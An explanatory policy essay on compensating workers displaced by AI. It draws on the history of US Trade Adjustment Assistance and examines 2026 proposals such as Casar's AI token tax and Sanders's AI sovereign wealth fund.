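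Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026, based on multiplying the study's figures for AI speeches by the share of them that concern work. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI may not yet have created a large, stable group of losers, and that visible job losses could change this.

### The precedent of Trade Adjustment Assistance

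The United States has tried compensating workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), created in 1962, paid for their retraining and gave them income support. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) says the program had served more than 5 million people since 1974.

To qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers had to show that imports or a shift of production abroad had contributed to their layoffs. *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, by Kim and Pelc, reports that individuals couldn't apply alone, many eligible workers never applied, and most Americans hadn't heard of the programme. An earlier study had estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised TAA payments by $0.23 per person and disability payments by $8. Using records of actual petitions, Kim and Pelc found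 that TAA payments rose by 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as the earlier estimate, which is still less than a tenth of the rise in disability payments.

Take-up of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also depended on politics. Fewer workers petitioned for it where their members of Congress spoke or voted against it, even after similar trade shocks. A programme that people must apply for can therefore fail to reach workers in districts whose politicians oppose it.

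The electoral evidence is mixed. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that job losses from trade reduced George W. Bush's 2004 vote less in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for help. Those areas may have differed in other ways, such as having more active unions. *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation* (Kim and Gulotty, 2024) found that compensation hurt incumbents in places that trade had barely touched. Kim and Gulotty argue that the payments alerted voters there to the harms of globalisation.

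Slow payment could also backfire. *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) reports that officials took an average of 153 days to decide a petition in 2009, against a legal limit of 40. Only 20 to 30 investigators handled petitions for the whole country. Some investigators were habitually slower than others, and cases reached them more or less at random, so some counties had longer delays by chance. Donald Trump gained more votes in those counties in 2016. This is good evidence that a badly run programme can turn voters against the policy it was supposed to make acceptable.

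Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lasted for decades partly because those who gained from trade supported it. *Compensating the losers* (2015) examined votes in Congress from 1980 to 2004 and found that pro-trade legislators with more exporters in their districts were more likely to support TAA spending, arguably to build broader support for trade. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Congress historically renewed TAA together with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals, and the programme lapsed in two stages.

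In July 2021 the programme reverted to narrower rules, which excluded many service workers. A year later it lost the power to accept anyone new. By March 2025, petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the U.S. Department of Labor could not legally carry out. Some workers had won certification before the deadline but got nothing because their employer laid them off after it, including many of the 1,925 affected at Electrolux in Tennessee. In 2026 the department still couldn't certify new workers. A bill from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2026) would revive the programme and let a single worker petition.

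TAA therefore lapsed without Congress voting to abolish it. The programme had an expiry date, and its renewal depended on a bargain over trade deals. Its beneficiaries were too few and scattered to secure that renewal.

### Identifying people who lose from AI

TAA investigators could look for a surge of imports or a factory that had moved, but AI leaves less evidence. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 claims clerks leaves 100 vacancies unfilled, sends 30 jobs to India and lays off 50 people after losing a large customer. It also gives the remaining clerks an AI tool that lets them handle more claims. AI may have contributed to all 180 lost jobs, or mostly to the 100 vacancies, and nobody can identify the graduates who would have filled those. Hiring freezes seem to account for most of AI's effect on young workers so far, and graduates who were never hired can't petition for compensation.

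Companies would also change their explanations for layoffs to suit the rules. If attributing layoffs to AI led to a tax or compulsory severance, the insurer would blame the lost customer instead. If it only gave the former clerks higher benefits at public expense, both the insurer and the clerks would have a reason to blame AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists the attribution of layoffs to AI as a key uncertainty about the bills it examines.

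A government can avoid the problem by helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, but this costs more. If AI caused one in ten job losses, such a programme would cost about ten times as much as one that could pay only people who lost their jobs to AI. The broader programme would be fairer to a clerk whose job moved to India, and faster, because officials wouldn't need to investigate why each person was laid off.

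### The American proposals of 2026

The bills with support from both parties would mostly collect data on AI's effects on jobs or provide training. GovAI counted six bills on AI's labour market effects introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, which prioritised better data and training. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which has Republican and Democratic sponsors. It would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and study a rapid retraining programme.

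Proposals for taxes to pay for help have come mainly from the left. Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, these jobs would have to be full-time and include health cover and paid leave.

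Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan is separate, though news reports sometimes present the two together. In a May article for *TIME*, she called for a tax on the energy that AI data centres use, alongside higher taxes on wealth and corporations (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026).

Rep. Greg Casar argues that a tax on AI use would raise more money as AI spread, even if employers replaced workers before AI companies made a profit. A supporter quoted in his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that the tax would raise little if forecasts of mass job loss were wrong. But it could still raise a lot in that case, because AI could become very widely used without replacing many people. The tax would then fall on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses as well as on an insurer that uses it to replace clerks.

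The opening rate of 3% may also be too low to pay for enough jobs. If the taxed companies earned $200 billion a year from AI, it would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Funding a million jobs would take a 30% rate, which would discourage AI use and so act partly as a restriction on it.

Data for Progress found that 74% of voters supported taxing AI companies to fund a job creation programme, 15 points more than supported the same tax to fund a basic income. Casar's bill fits this widespread preference for jobs over cash because it offers work, but it wouldn't help a displaced clerk who couldn't do building or care work.

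Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, goes much further. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That would replace less than 3% of the clerk's salary. The same $350 billion a year could instead pay $20,000 each to 17.5 million people who had lost their jobs. Companies that reinvest their profits pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money.

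Sanders justifies public ownership by arguing that AI builds on humanity's collective knowledge. There is also an economic argument for it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do all essential work. In that model, wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, and only policies that spread the income from capital reduce inequality for long. But the scarce resource in the model is hardware, such as computing power and robots, so a fund of AI company shares would have this lasting effect only if those companies owned much of the hardware.

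Critics quoted by The Center Square say Sanders's plan would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Some who share his aims also object. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership ties the public interest to AI companies' profits. A government that depended on those profits to pay every citizen might hesitate to regulate the companies or slow the replacement of workers.

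Neither bill is close to becoming law. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors, and Casar's had only been introduced. Both expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced, and a Republican president could veto them. Some Republicans, including Trump, are interested in public stakes in AI companies, but his Treasury secretary would put the shares into investment accounts for children. A deal on public ownership could therefore pass without compensating people who lose their jobs.

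AI companies might support compensation for job losses, as exporters once supported TAA. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake. Neither company answered when asked whether it supported the bills. AI companies would probably support compensation only while they needed public goodwill, and TAA lost its backing in the same way.

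### Acting before the losses or after them

Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would start only if AI displaced many workers. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), he thinks it will be too late to legislate once jobs are gone and wealth is concentrated.

The logic of insurance suggests that compensation would have broader support before workers know who will lose their jobs. Suppose 100 workers each face a 10% risk of losing their job, and paying $20,000 to each worker who does would cost each of the others about $2,200. Beforehand, all 100 have a reason to want the benefit. Once ten have lost their jobs and the other 90 know they are safe, those 90 would be paying for protection they no longer need. The delays in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) suggest that it is also worth acting early to leave time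 to hire staff.

The argument for waiting is that people don't support compensation for a risk they barely feel. Forecasts have done little to change voters' views on policy, and some messages about AI made people less willing to act. Kim and Gulotty's results suggest that early compensation might also alarm voters and lose incumbents votes in places with few job losses, which is where most of it would go. That danger is probably smaller with AI, because most people already expect it to destroy jobs.

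Actual job losses may not be enough to build a coalition either. TAA's beneficiaries had lost their jobs and still couldn't keep the programme going, and unemployed people often don't vote. People who lose their jobs to AI would need allies among those who still have work. The best time to pass a law may therefore be after the first visible layoffs, when the remaining clerks have seen colleagues lose their jobs but don't yet know whether they are next.

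A government could also pass a law now that takes effect later. Bores proposes this, and Casar's rising tax rate partly works this way. Such a law should be easier to pass because taxpayers would owe little at first. But it would be easy to repeal while nobody was receiving money from it, and an expiry date like TAA's could end it before it had paid anyone.

Casar's tax would stay at its lowest rate as long as US unemployment was 5% or less, even if employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept falling. Tying the rate to those workers' employment would raise the tax sooner, but the tax would also rise if high interest rates or a slump in technology hiring reduced their employment.
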